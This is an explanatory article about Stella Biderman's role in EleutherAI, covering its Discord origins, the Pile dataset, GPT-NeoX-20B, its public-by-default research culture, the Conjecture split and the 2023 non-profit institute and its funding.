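# Stella Biderman's role in founding and leading EleutherAI

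## How EleutherAI began and what Biderman did there, 2020 to early 2022

Stella Biderman is a mathematician and AI researcher who runs EleutherAI, a non-profit institute that builds AI models, datasets and software and publishes them for anyone to study. She studied mathematics and philosophy at the University of Chicago and computer science at Georgia Tech. The publisher Manning's biography, *Stella Biderman*, lists her as a machine learning researcher at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on Discord, a chat platform, and became an institute in early 2023. It now has 15 full- and part-time staff and still works mainly on its public Discord server.

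The volunteers wanted to build a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment, which lets it write and answer questions. A model stores what it learns in a very large set of numbers called weights (or parameters). Whoever has the weights can run the model, alter it and examine how it works. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. A model is fully open if the developer also publishes the training data and code, so that others can reproduce it. Training also takes compute, meaning processors and time on them, and in 2020 a large model needed far more than a hobbyist could pay for.

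OpenAI had just described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. It had published the weights of its previous model, GPT-2, but VentureBeat reported early in 2021 that OpenAI kept GPT-3 and its training data to itself, offered access through a commercial interface and gave Microsoft an exclusive licence. Outside researchers could send GPT-3 text and get text back, but could not inspect the model or its training data. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) recall in *EleutherAI*, a paper Biderman co-wrote, that the early members wanted a model of similar ability that the public could use and study, partly so that its dangers would not stay "hidden behind closed doors".

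### The founding

EleutherAI started as a joke on Shawn Presser's machine learning Discord server. Programmer Connor Leahy saw a paper there that seemed to put training very large models within reach. He suggested that the people on the server "give OpenAI a run for their money", in the wording of the Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI*. Leo Gao answered, "this but unironically".

Leahy already had free access to a large number of TPUs, the chips Google designs for machine learning, from an earlier attempt to reproduce GPT-2. EleutherAI (2021) writes in its one-year retrospective that nobody expected to get very far, but it was the height of a pandemic and they had little else to do. Their discussions soon filled Presser's channels, so the group opened its own server, "LibreAI", on 7 July 2020. A vote on a better name drew good suggestions but few votes, and Leahy announced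 EleutherAI as the winner, from *eleutheria*, the ancient Greek word for liberty.

Sid Black was the third founder. Black's messages in the retrospective are largely complaints about Mesh TensorFlow, the obscure software library the group needed to spread one model over many TPUs. Even with the library working, the TPUs would not have been enough, because the team calculated that a model of GPT-3's size would take them more than two years to train, according to VentureBeat.

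### Whether Biderman was a founder

Biderman was not a founder of EleutherAI, if "founder" means one of the people who set up the server. EleutherAI names Leahy, Black and Gao as its founders, as did VentureBeat about half a year after the server was set up. In her note in the 2021 retrospective, Biderman wrote that a friend had introduced her to EleutherAI "last summer". The copy of Wikipedia at iiab.live credits the retrospective to Biderman, Leahy, Gao and Eric Hallahan. Leahy and Gao signed their notes in it as "EleutherAI Cofounder", while Biderman signed hers as "Mathematician and AI Researcher". An undated biography from the LGBTQ+ Bar, written while she was still a master's student, describes her only as "active in EleutherAI".

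The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) tells the story differently. It describes Biderman as "livid" on a Discord channel over OpenAI's decision, and says "she and other members of Discord came together" to build an open alternative. Read alone, this account suggests that Biderman was one of the originators, but her quoted words don't go that far. She says "we were concerned" that the leading research institute did not seem to value giving people access, and someone who arrived in the first weeks might well talk that way about a group she now leads. Biderman also used the collective "we" in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to a US Senate forum, and named no founders there.

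Biderman joined sometime in the about eleven weeks between the opening of the server and the end of that summer, which makes her a very early member.

### The Pile and the CoreWeave deal

Accounts of what Biderman then did tend to give her generous credit. Mozilla's short biography, *Stella Biderman*, mentions "her work creating models like GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX-20B" and others. These were all group projects, and for several of them the group published a more exact list of who did what.

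The volunteers' first finished project was a dataset. OpenAI had released none of GPT-3's training text, and the usual substitute, the Common Crawl archive of web pages, was full of junk. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) combined 825 GiB of English text from 22 sources, including filtered web pages, biomedical papers, computer code, court opinions, patents, philosophy articles and emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. The team repeated the sources it rated highly, so one training pass through the Pile includes Wikipedia three times.

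To test the Pile, they trained models of GPT-2's size on it and on two versions of Common Crawl. The Pile models predicted text better on all 22 of its components. This result was almost certain because the other models had never trained on most of those sources, but the Pile models also did better on separate language tests.

Gao led the project and wrote the main code. Biderman coordinated it and led the data analysis, the documentation and the analysis of broader impact. She also wrote the passages on copyright law and on whether the people who wrote the texts had consented. Both issues applied directly to the finished dataset, because about an eighth of it was Books3, a collection of books copied from a private file-sharing site. A year later Biderman, Kieran Bicheno and Gao followed up with *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022), a structured record of the dataset for people who might want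 to use it.

The Pile paper went online on New Year's Day 2021. The next day Biderman posted an announcement to the whole server: the group had found the compute to train a GPT-3. It would come from CoreWeave, a cloud company that VentureBeat described at the time as a cryptocurrency miner with a sideline in renting out machines for graphics and machine learning. CoreWeave would supply the GPUs, the processors on which most AI training runs. In exchange EleutherAI would do three things:

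- say "thank you" to CoreWeave "very loudly";
- distil the model, which means training a smaller one to imitate it so that it costs less to run;
- publish the weights openly.

Biderman wrote that neither side would pay the other. She added that the group had planned to do the distilling and publishing anyway, so by her account its only new obligation was to thank the other side.

Biderman said CoreWeave agreed to this because it liked open source code and the idea of "breaking Microsoft's monopoly". VentureBeat gave a more plainly commercial reason, that CoreWeave wanted a GPT-3-like model its own customers could use. CoreWeave did get a small head start, because people could try the finished model on a service it ran with another company, Anlatan, a week before the weights came out. VentureBeat wrote that CoreWeave approached the group, and Leahy explained the terms to the press in nearly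 the words Biderman had used on the server. Neither account names a negotiator, so the announcement is evidence that Biderman was speaking for the project by then, but not that she brought in the compute.

### The models and the test software

While they waited for CoreWeave's hardware, the volunteers continued to train models on TPUs. GPT-Neo had two versions, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. They thought of it as practice and left the weights in storage for months before releasing them on 21 March 2021. The release drew much more interest than they had expected. GPT-J followed in June with 6 billion parameters and performed about as well as the GPT-3 version of similar size. InfoQ (2021) reported that new training software had made GPT-J 125% more efficient to train than GPT-Neo.

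Biderman's contribution to GPT-Neo and GPT-J is small or unknown. The reference list of Phang and colleagues names five authors for GPT-Neo, with Biderman last, after Black, Gao, Phil Wang and Leahy. GPT-J's two authors are Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki.

The Evaluation Harness, also from 2021, is the group's software for testing language models. Gao is its first author and Biderman its third. It runs standard tests on any model in the same way each time, which matters because scores can change a lot when the method changes. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) gave several models the same multiple-choice science questions in two common formats. Switching from one format to the other raised Mistral-7B's score from 50% to 72% but lowered the score of EleutherAI's own GPT-NeoX-20B from 38% to 27%. A table that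 mixes scores from different laboratories can therefore rank models by their question format as much as by their ability. Biderman was one of the 2024 paper's three lead authors.

VQGAN-CLIP, a departure from the group's main work, generates images from text by combining two existing models. VQGAN turns a list of numbers into an image, and CLIP, from OpenAI, measures how well an image fits a piece of text. The method starts from random noise, uses CLIP to score the result against the user's description, adjusts VQGAN's input numbers to raise the score, and repeats this a few hundred times. It requires no new training, and it ran on the processors that Google offers free online. But it was slow, taking about three minutes per image on a processor where competing models took ten to sixteen seconds.

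In *VQGAN-CLIP*, Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate how well images matched their text descriptions. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the best competitor. The researchers tested only twelve descriptions, which they chose themselves, but they used the best of five images from each competitor and only the first from VQGAN-CLIP. Katherine Crowson had the idea of combining VQGAN and CLIP and led the development, while Biderman led the experiments and the writing. The paper appeared a year after the method became public in April 2021. Crowson and colleagues acknowledge Ryan Murdock, who developed a very similar technique at the same time and turned down an offer of co-authorship.

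Biderman's largest recorded role is in GPT-NeoX-20B, the model that came out of the CoreWeave deal. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes Black as "lead developer and overall point person" and Biderman as "lead scientist and project manager", and also lists Biderman under the training infrastructure, scaling experiments, evaluations and carbon emissions accounting. The model trained on the Pile for about 1,830 hours on 96 GPUs. It beat the largest comparable open model, Meta's 13-billion-parameter FairSeq, on 22 of 32 tests, lost on four and tied on the rest.

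The January 2021 announcement had promised a model on the scale of GPT-3, and the group had code that could in principle handle 175 billion parameters, but a worldwide GPU shortage delayed the hardware for months. The model whose weights EleutherAI published on 9 February 2022 had 20 billion parameters, roughly a ninth as many as GPT-3. It was still the largest open-weight language model of its kind at the time. By the end of the year, it was in a three-way tie for sixth, by EleutherAI's own count in its second retrospective.

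### The reasons given for release

Publishing a large language model was contested in 2021. OpenAI and others withheld theirs, citing the risk of misuse, and people raised the same concern with EleutherAI. The group responded with a blog post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?*. InfoQ attributed it to Leahy, so it is better evidence of the collective's thinking than of Biderman's. The post gave three reasons for releasing a model.

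One was that some safety research requires access to a model's weights, especially interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. Some abilities also appear only in large models. GPT-3 had been running for a year without catastrophe, so models of that size looked safe to study, and it seemed wise to study them before more dangerous ones arrived.

Another argument in the post was that more than 99% of the damage had happened when OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, because the only secret had been that such a model was possible. Any well-funded organisation could now build one, and the post listed half a dozen that already had.

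The last concerned disinformation. Troll farms were cheap and already operating, so keeping language models scarce would protect nobody, and people would do better to study the attacks and build defences. However, EleutherAI would not release a model of unprecedented size, say a quadrillion parameters, because no one could know what such a system might do.

The second argument was only partly right. Well-funded groups did catch up, and by the end of 2022 the largest public model matched GPT-3 in size. But the post also argued that if a bunch of volunteers with donated compute could build such a model, "just about anyone can". The largest model these volunteers built, using a company's GPUs, was about a ninth the size of GPT-3.

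Black and colleagues restated the case for release when they published GPT-NeoX-20B, this time with Biderman as a lead author. They conceded that publication might speed up work on more capable AI, but expected the effect to be small because the organisations pushing hardest already had bigger models. They expected people without money or computing power to benefit most. They also argued, without offering evidence, that companies and governments were far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm with a language model. They added that their reasoning depended on the circumstances of this particular release.

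EleutherAI's researchers could cite several published studies that had relied on earlier public models as proof that open weights lead to research. Demand was slower to appear for their checkpoints, copies of the weights saved partway through training so that others could study how a model changes as it learns. About a year later, EleutherAI reported that it had promised these to anyone who asked and had received "zero serious requests".

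## Research carried out in public, and why it stalled in 2022

EleutherAI did its research in public, which was more unusual than giving away its models and datasets, as other groups also did. Phang and colleagues describe a "public-by-default" convention, under which members plan, discuss and run projects in Discord channels that anyone who joins the server can read and write in. There is no formal membership, so nobody has to apply. Only a few channels, for administration and moderation, are private. The group rarely used video calls, so almost all of its discussion stayed in a searchable written record.

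Working in public differs from open publication, in which researchers work in private and share the results when they are ready. It also differs from releasing a model's weights, which a company can do after training the model in secret. Phang's team compares EleutherAI with two groups that also gave their work away. BigScience, a large research collaboration that built and released language models, organised itself through an invitation-only Slack workspace. LAION, which published two enormous image datasets, had a public Discord server but made heavy use of private threads and did a substantial part of its research on a second, private server. As far as Phang's team knew, EleutherAI was the only major research lab that worked mainly in public view.

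### How a project ran

Nobody at EleutherAI assigned projects. A typical project began when a member brought up a new paper, or a question left open by an earlier project, in a discussion channel. That member usually ran the first experiments alone and, if other people took an interest, recruited some of them. Once the group had a clear enough plan, it could ask for a share of EleutherAI's pooled compute and might get its own channel for technical discussion. People outside the project could follow its progress there, and they sometimes offered advice or a fix. When the work was finished, someone announced it to the whole server.

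The tuned lens is a method for finding what a language model would predict if it stopped partway through its calculation. Biderman, Igor Ostrovsky and a blogger known as nostalgebraist developed it early in 2022 from an older method of nostalgebraist's. Then Ostrovsky started a company, the others were busy, and the project stalled. Nora Belrose, who had heard from a friend about the research in one of the server's channels, eventually picked it up. According to EleutherAI, her job was only to finish developing the original idea, but it grew into a collection of new projects.

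Phang and colleagues claim that working this way had several benefits. Researchers with similar problems dropped in and offered suggestions. Phang and colleagues also think the relaxed tone of Discord, a platform associated with gaming, made members more willing to share half-tested ideas and failed experiments, which are seldom published. Newcomers could read through a project's history and start helping. Some with very little background in computer science were leading projects within weeks.

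Ideas also turned into experiments quickly. In July 2021 OpenAI released image-generating models on the grounds that they could produce only the fixed categories of picture they had been trained on. Within six days Katherine Crowson, under the handle RiversHaveWings, combined them with CLIP, as in VQGAN-CLIP, so people could use them to make pictures from written descriptions.

All of this comes from the authors' own experience. They compare EleutherAI's rules with those of other groups, but not its results, and they have no figures for how many newcomers tried to help and gave up. EleutherAI also had free compute and a famous goal, and either might have drawn the same people to a private server. Working in public doesn't guarantee an audience, either. While GPT-NeoX-20B was training, the team left its live progress charts public but didn't announce them, to see who was watching. As far as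 EleutherAI could tell, the first person to notice was an anonymous user of the message board 4chan, whom everyone else there ignored for over a week.

### What it cost

Phang and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers joined a project full of enthusiasm and then did less and less, or delivered their part late or not at all. The group had already handled routine chores badly while training GPT-NeoX-20B. It had not set aside enough storage for the model's checkpoints, so somebody had to move the files by hand before the disk filled up. More than once nobody remembered, and the training run crashed.

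Working in public also let other people take ideas without giving credit, and a company or a rich university group could carry out an idea faster than volunteers could. EleutherAI's members wrote up stray findings on their blog and cited their own tweets to show who had an idea first. One was a 2021 tweet by Biderman about rotary embeddings, a technique for telling a model the order of the words in a text. They concede that this approach doesn't always work, but they decided to accept the losses.

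Harmful information was a harder problem. EleutherAI could think carefully before releasing a model, but it could not vet every message in an open chat room. By the time anyone had doubts about a message, other people would have read it. The only solution in the paper is to rely on community norms.

### The lull

The loss of volunteers nearly ended EleutherAI in 2022. After EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B in February, research on the server dwindled until members sometimes wondered whether the project was over. EleutherAI calls April to July of that year its "identity crisis".

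Leahy and Black had started a company, Conjecture. Gao, the other founder, joined OpenAI to work on alignment, though he still took part in discussions on the server. Ben Wang, who created GPT-J with one collaborator, also went to OpenAI. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, hired most of the people with experience of text-to-image models. It let them publish their work, but their research gradually moved off the server.

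Louis Castricato had found a single Discord channel too small for his plans, so in spring 2022 he set up CarperAI to build open tools for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model trains on people's judgments of its answers. OpenAI had used the method to make its models follow instructions, and Castricato saw no open-source group trying to do the same. By early 2023 CarperAI had 13 full-time staff, more than 40 volunteers and two published software libraries. It is unclear whether CarperAI had left EleutherAI. Phang and colleagues, including Castricato, described it in 2022 as a lab within EleutherAI. When EleutherAI announced its new institute in early 2023, it listed CarperAI among three groups that had left, along with Conjecture and MedARC, a group working on medical uses of AI.

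Biderman was part of the drift too. In mid-2022 she and another member were heavily involved in BigScience, the invitation-only collaboration.

Each departure made the next more likely. People wanted to be where the research was happening, and as members left to work elsewhere, less of it happened on the server. EleutherAI was especially vulnerable because its volunteers were there for the company and the interesting work, and each departure reduced both. Almost the only research it led as an organisation in those months was the belated paper on VQGAN-CLIP. The server stayed open to everyone throughout, so openness alone was not enough to keep research going.

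In April 2022, Leahy wrote in a comment on the LessWrong copy of Conjecture's launch announcement, *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, that EleutherAI had several projects under way and that progress didn't seem to be slowing down. But he also said that he and Black had less time for EleutherAI, and that releasing larger models with it was no longer their priority. Black was the technical lead of that work.

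### Conjecture

Conjecture, based in London, launched in March 2022 and announced itself on 8 April. Its third founder was Gabriel Alfour. Leahy said the company had been in the making for nearly a year, so he was already planning it before GPT-NeoX-20B began training.

Leahy left the volunteer model behind partly because he thought people won't do boring work without pay. EleutherAI compares running the group to herding cats, if the cats were the smartest people you had ever met and had "crippling ADHD". Leahy also thought the hard problems ahead needed a more structured organisation, with employees.

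The other was secrecy. Leahy worried about infohazards, information that could do harm if it spread. He thought it almost certain that alignment researchers, in trying to make models more reliable, would also find ways to make them more powerful. He wrote on LessWrong that EleutherAI had done an "astoundingly good job" of not pushing every discovery it made, given its openness, but that there were obvious limits to what such a community could contain. Conjecture therefore kept its research private by default. Staff would review each piece of work before publishing it, and the company would release models only case by case, after consulting outside alignment researchers.

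Conjecture (2022) chose to be a for-profit company. Its investors included Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Patrick and John Collison, Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried, and it raised about $10 million from venture capitalists. The founders kept a supermajority of the voting shares, and Leahy held the only board seat.

Venture capital is an unusual way to fund research that a company may never publish, and people asked about this in that weekend's public question session, adamShimi's *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (2022). Leahy answered that charitable funders imposed more hurdles and conditions than Silicon Valley investors, and had not generally been willing to give an unproven team the eight-figure sum it wanted. He expected products to be the easy part, because economic opportunities were "falling from the sky like candy". When another questioner asked how Conjecture would show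 rival companies that it wasn't racing them to build more powerful AI, Leahy said he had no concrete way to prove it.

Conjecture began with three founders and five employees in a shared office, and had 18 full-time staff by early 2023. Much of its early research was in interpretability. One topic was polysemanticity, in which a single unit in a neural network responds to several unrelated things, making it hard to say what the unit does. The company also explored the idea that models like GPT-3 are best understood as simulators, which can imitate many kinds of writer or character, rather than as agents with their own goals. It ran an incubator called Refine for independent alignment researchers.

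Conjecture and EleutherAI were closely connected, mostly through people. Leahy described them on LessWrong as "separate entities" whose policies did not affect each other. Neither organisation's account of the split mentions shared ownership or payments between them, and EleutherAI did not form a non-profit until early 2023, so it probably could not have owned a stake in Conjecture in 2022. They did share a backer, Nat Friedman, whom Phang and colleagues thank for supporting EleutherAI. Most of Conjecture's founders and early staff came from the EleutherAI server. Leahy and Black continued to help moderate it and choose projects for almost a year after Conjecture's launch, and stepped down as leaders only when the EleutherAI Institute was announced. Leahy wrote that he was handing "full control and responsibility" to trusted friends, although he took a seat on the new board.

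By the end of 2024 Conjecture was promoting a plan for what it called "Cognitive Software". In March 2026 Leahy announced that the project was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI as its US director. ControlAI is a non-profit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI.

### Two answers to the same problem

Biderman later came to the same diagnosis as Leahy. According to EleutherAI, she concluded that the group was too chaotic and could not hold on to people while teaching them skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and asking them to work for free. She had job offers from language model companies, but didn't think it would be right to stop working on open source AI. She spent the summer of 2022 planning a non-profit that could pay people and would bring research back to the public server. Biderman was already helping to run EleutherAI when it published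 this account.

Only one of Leahy's two complaints separates him from Biderman. Wages solve the problem of boring work, and paid researchers can still work in a public channel. Leahy and Biderman disagreed about whether research should stay private until someone decides to publish it, or be public unless someone has a reason to hold it back.

Leahy's best argument is that publication can't be undone. A group that starts in private can always publish later, but one that starts in public has usually revealed a finding before it realises that it could have withheld it. Something like this had already happened at EleutherAI. After GPT-NeoX-20B had trained on the whole Pile once, the team kept training it to see what would happen, and the model kept improving. A few months later DeepMind published its "Chinchilla" results, which showed that developers had been training large models on too little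 text. The volunteers had come across an early sign of this by accident and had not recognised it, though their training charts were public. If they had wanted to keep such a finding from companies racing to build stronger models, they would have had no time to decide whether to release it.

He thought the case for releasing the language models of the day was somewhat stronger than the case against. But in the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, an interview from after Conjecture's launch, he said that EleutherAI had never believed in making everything public, and that he strongly disagreed with associated groups that did. He also said, without specifying which, that some of EleutherAI's downstream effects "may not have been a good idea". He called it hopeless to tell people not to build AI. By March 2023 he had become willing at least to ask, and signed an open letter calling for a six-month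 pause in training the most powerful systems.

The first argument for Biderman's choice to keep research public is that it helped EleutherAI recruit. EleutherAI could never match what AI companies paid, but it could let anyone talk to people doing serious research while they were doing it. Biderman thought this was why people came to the server, including those who never joined a project. If the research had moved into private channels, Belrose might never have heard of the tuned lens, and EleutherAI would have become a poorer version of the labs that were hiring its volunteers.

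Keeping the work public did not reduce the risk of spreading harmful information, and EleutherAI still had only its community norms to guard against it. The risk was probably smaller than before, now that EleutherAI's models were no longer the largest. Belrose went further in EleutherAI's second retrospective, writing that too many people in alignment believe open models and open publication are bad for the world, and that she disagreed "pretty strongly".

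Secrecy also hinders safety research, because outsiders can't check claims whose reasons are kept private. In adamShimi's question session, someone asked Leahy whether the interpretability tools of 2022 would still work on more general AI systems, and how. Leahy said he expected they would, but that explaining why might be an infohazard, so he would first put the explanation through Conjecture's internal review. Another reader later asked what the review had decided and got no reply.

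## Becoming a non-profit institute, and who pays for it

Biderman's plan for a non-profit started with the Discord server, because an institute would be of little use if nobody was doing research on the server. According to EleutherAI, she thought the core problem was getting people to organise their work there again. She had decided against a job at a language model company, and she started giving people something to join.

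In the second half of 2022 she opened a channel for Pythia, her project to train a family of models and study how they change during training. She persuaded Aran Komatsuzaki, one of GPT-J's two creators, to run a project on the server about T5, an older type of language model from Google, and Katherine Crowson to run one on image generation. She also helped current and former contributors find money to do EleutherAI work as a part-time job.

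During her months on BigScience, Biderman met Hailey Schoelkopf, who did much of the work on Pythia, and Colin Raffel of the University of North Carolina, who later joined the Institute's board.

EleutherAI says the plan worked, "slowly but surely". The first Pythia models came out on 16 December 2022, and two papers cited them within a week. Soon nearly a dozen people were writing interpretability papers, and the original channel got so crowded that EleutherAI gave the subject its own section of the server. But Biderman also had help from Stability AI, which had hired most of the image researchers a few months earlier. EleutherAI calls this help "critical support" but doesn't give an amount. The new projects and the new money arrived at the same time, so it's hard to tell which brought people back.

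### The launch in March 2023

EleutherAI announced the Institute in March 2023, explaining that most contributors could not keep doing AI research on top of a forty-hour working week. It called this "the biggest blocker" to what it could accomplish, and said that more than twenty regular contributors were now working full-time on research.

According to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*, twenty scientists could now work full-time for EleutherAI. That figure may not be a count of employees. The announcement doesn't identify who was paying them, and Biderman still had a job at Booz Allen Hamilton that summer.

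Biderman told The NonProfit Times by email that a formal organisation could employ people full-time and plan longer projects than volunteers could. A company could also have done both. Shivanshu Purohit, the chief engineer, said a non-profit was "more on brand with Eleuther's image". Purohit added that it let the group take money from Stability AI and from Hugging Face, a company that makes tools for building AI applications. But companies often fund other companies, so the funding explains why EleutherAI needed a legal form better than it explains why the group chose a non-profit.

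Three people ran the Institute at first. Biderman was its executive director and also led research, while Curtis Huebner led the alignment work and Purohit the engineering. EleutherAI said its board of directors would include Leahy and Raffel. The NonProfit Times called it a board of advisers, which would have had no legal control over the Institute, but EleutherAI's own wording is the better evidence. Leahy's seat was slightly odd, because he ran a company that kept its research private by default and was now helping to oversee an institute that promised not to hide its research from the public. Biderman liked to describe EleutherAI as a research institute with open doors, where anyone could walk in, listen to a meeting and even join the discussion.

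In late 2026 Biderman is the only person under "Leadership" on EleutherAI's *Staff* page. Huebner and Purohit are not among the 13 people on it. Nora Belrose heads interpretability, Quentin Anthony heads high-performance computing, and Aviya Skowron heads policy and ethics. The page lists no directors, so it is unclear whether Leahy and Raffel still serve. A charity's board can normally overrule or replace its executive director, but the website doesn't show who has that power over Biderman.

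### Where the money came from

In its first two years, EleutherAI ran mostly on donated compute. CoreWeave supplied the GPUs for GPT-NeoX-20B, and Google provided TPUs through its TPU Research Cloud. According to Analytics India Magazine, the TPU Research Cloud gives accepted researchers free use of clusters of more than 1,000 TPUs.

When the Institute launched, Biderman, posting on Reddit as StellaAthena, thanked six donors:

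- Stability AI
- Hugging Face
- CoreWeave
- Nat Friedman, the former head of the code-sharing site GitHub
- Lambda Labs, which rents out GPUs
- Canva, which makes design software

She gave no amounts and did not separate cash from compute, so the list can't show who mattered most.

EleutherAI then received money from charitable foundations. In November 2023 the US tax authorities recognised the Institute as a 501(c)(3) organisation, a status for charities, churches, schools and scientific bodies. A 501(c)(3) generally pays no federal income tax on money it raises for its purpose, and American donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, it has no shareholders and nobody may take its surplus as profit. Omidyar Network, the philanthropic venture of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, approved $250,000 for EleutherAI on 12 December 2023.

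Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, recommended a much bigger grant of $2,642,273 over four years, or about $660,000 a year. The money was for Belrose to research interpretability and hire others to help, so Biderman presumably can't move it to other projects.

Few public figures exist for the Institute's total income. Holdings' *Eleutherai Institute*, a profile by a company that sells accounting services to non-profits, lists annual revenue of $2.8 million and assets of $845,000, but doesn't give the year or any figure for spending. The revenue is consistent with the yearly budget of under $3 million that The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in February 2025. If both figures are about right, the Open Philanthropy grant covers nearly a quarter of a typical year's budget, and the Institute's assets would fund it for less than four months.

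EleutherAI is also tiny beside the best-known American non-profit in its field, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. Ai2 took in $206 million in 2024 and spent $145 million, according to ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*. Its income was more than 70 times EleutherAI's. The comparison probably makes EleutherAI look a little poorer than it is, because EleutherAI has always relied on borrowed processors, and US charities' tax returns don't count free use of someone else's equipment as revenue.

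### The $100 million offer

Biderman told the Chronicle that she turned down an offer from a prominent Silicon Valley venture capitalist, who promised to raise $100 million for EleutherAI if its leaders would give up its 501(c)(3) status. She is the only source for this story, and the Chronicle doesn't name the investor. Even if the offer was made as she describes, the investor might not have managed to raise the money.

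The condition is unsurprising, because venture capitalists make money by buying shares and selling them later for more, and a charity has no shares to sell.

EleutherAI's budget is $3 million a year, so $100 million would pay for about 33 years at its present size. But a venture capitalist would expect it to compete with companies like OpenAI. The Chronicle put the cost of training what was then OpenAI's latest model at more than $100 million, and Google's Gemini at $191 million. The offer might have paid to train one such model, and then EleutherAI would have needed another investor.

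GPT-3, the model EleutherAI's founders set out to copy, cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, more than the Institute's entire annual budget. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek impressed people by claiming to have trained a leading model for only about $6 million, which is still double what EleutherAI spends in a year. Biderman told the Chronicle that EleutherAI no longer tries to build the largest open models because others with far more money are doing it.

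EleutherAI loses staff by staying a charity. In 2022 the group was losing unpaid volunteers. The Institute solved that problem by paying people, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired away some of its employees at three or four times the pay. Ted Schmitt of Ai2, which faces the same competition, told the Chronicle that believing in the work helps to keep engineers but "only goes so far".

### How independent EleutherAI is

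Biderman told the Chronicle that the world needs experts in developing AI "who don't have a vested financial interest in its commercial success". EleutherAI fits this description if a financial interest means a share of the profits, because nobody owns it. Biderman says she gave up the chance to change that.

Many of EleutherAI's funders have a financial interest in AI. Five of the six donors Biderman thanked at the launch were technology companies, and four of those sold AI models, tools or computing power. The sixth, Friedman, had also invested in Conjecture. The Chronicle still listed Hugging Face and Stability AI among EleutherAI's backers in 2025. Omidyar Network, one of its foundation funders, bought a stake in Anthropic in 2024, which it said was to hold the company to its ethical commitments.

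Most of these companies benefit when good models are free. Stability AI published its own, and cloud companies rent out the processors to run them. EleutherAI was already open, so they had no need to push it in that direction. A conflict is more likely where EleutherAI's research could embarrass a donor, for instance if a donor's model scored poorly on its Evaluation Harness. Neither the Chronicle nor The Decoder reports that any donor has interfered. But without a breakdown of the Institute's income, outsiders can't judge how much leverage a donor would have, because that depends on how much losing the donor would hurt the Institute.

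Biderman also had a job at Booz Allen, a government contractor. The company's profile of her, *Making AI Research Transparent and Accessible* (28 June 2023), describes her as a lead scientist there and as executive director of EleutherAI. She first worked at Booz Allen with a group that advised government agencies on technology they might use in two to five years. By 2023 most of her work there was on large language models, and she said that few employers would support her in pursuing her EleutherAI research "during work hours". Almost four months after the institute's launch, Booz Allen was in effect donating part of its director's time. Neither side hid the arrangement. An undated biography from Manning lists both jobs, and it is unclear whether she still holds the one at Booz Allen.

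When Biderman asks foundations for money, they ask her, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?" OpenAI was also a non-profit when it began in 2015, and it took in about $137 million in donations over its first four years. In 2019 it restructured around a company that could pay investors a limited profit, with the non-profit's board in charge. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it needed the change to raise enough money for advanced research.

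In the Chronicle, Biderman replied mainly by pointing to her own conduct. "If making a lot of money was my goal, that would be easy," she said. She thinks AI research is already past the crossroads and took the wrong road several years ago, and she has spent most of her effort since then pushing the other way.

Refusing $100 million is decent evidence of what Biderman wants, assuming it happened as she tells it, but it doesn't bind a future director or board. The tax status is also a limited safeguard, because a charity can set up a company to raise money, as OpenAI did. EleutherAI's choice of work should reassure funders more. OpenAI sought investors because it wanted to train ever larger models, which EleutherAI has stopped trying to do. EleutherAI also gives away its models, data and code, so it has little to offer an investor besides its staff.

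Government money would make EleutherAI less dependent on companies. In her statement to the US Senate's AI forum in late 2023, Biderman urged senators to have the Department of Energy sponsor more AI research and to fund the National AI Research Resource, a scheme to give researchers access to compute. EleutherAI already had some of this support, though she presented its situation as an exception that should be the norm. With the Canadian institute Mila and the German non-profit LAION, it held what she called the only major grant for advancing AI on the government's largest supercomputer, and it was teaching staff at Oak Ridge National Laboratory about large language models.

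She argued that other countries were doing better. She regularly met French and Chinese doctoral students doing work that Americans "would not dream of", and they always credited their governments for the compute. Of the five largest public language models at the time, she said, only the smallest came from the United States. The students are anecdotal evidence, and EleutherAI stood to gain from the spending she recommended. The count of models is stronger evidence and easier to check, but it covers only what organisations published, and the American companies with the most compute had mostly chosen not to publish their largest models. She put copyright ahead of funding, telling the senators that if they took away one thing, it should be the need for clear copyright law on AI training.

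### What incorporation changed

EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff, fewer than the twenty-odd full-time researchers it announced at the launch, though some of those may have been paid by other organizations. EleutherAI says that "a dozen or so" regular volunteers and outside collaborators work alongside the staff. The Chronicle wrote of hundreds of volunteers in 2025, a difference more likely due to how volunteers were counted than to a fall in their number. EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* gives more than 200 active members a month and more than 150 community researchers, so the Chronicle's figure probably includes people who help only occasionally.

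As a charity, the Institute can also fund other groups, which would have been difficult for a Discord server that wasn't a legal entity. The Institute says it has passed on more than $1 million to community projects, but not over how many years. That total is more than a third of one year's budget. It also offers fiscal sponsorship, which means accepting donations on behalf of groups without charity status. The communities it supports include the Data Provenance Initiative, whose volunteers trace where AI training data came from and who owns it, and UniverseTBD, which builds AI tools for astrophysicists.

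Anyone can still join the server, and EleutherAI says it makes little distinction there between employees, volunteers and people from other institutions. Some beginners led projects in the server's early days, but it now caters to researchers, and EleutherAI asks people who want to learn about AI research to mostly watch.

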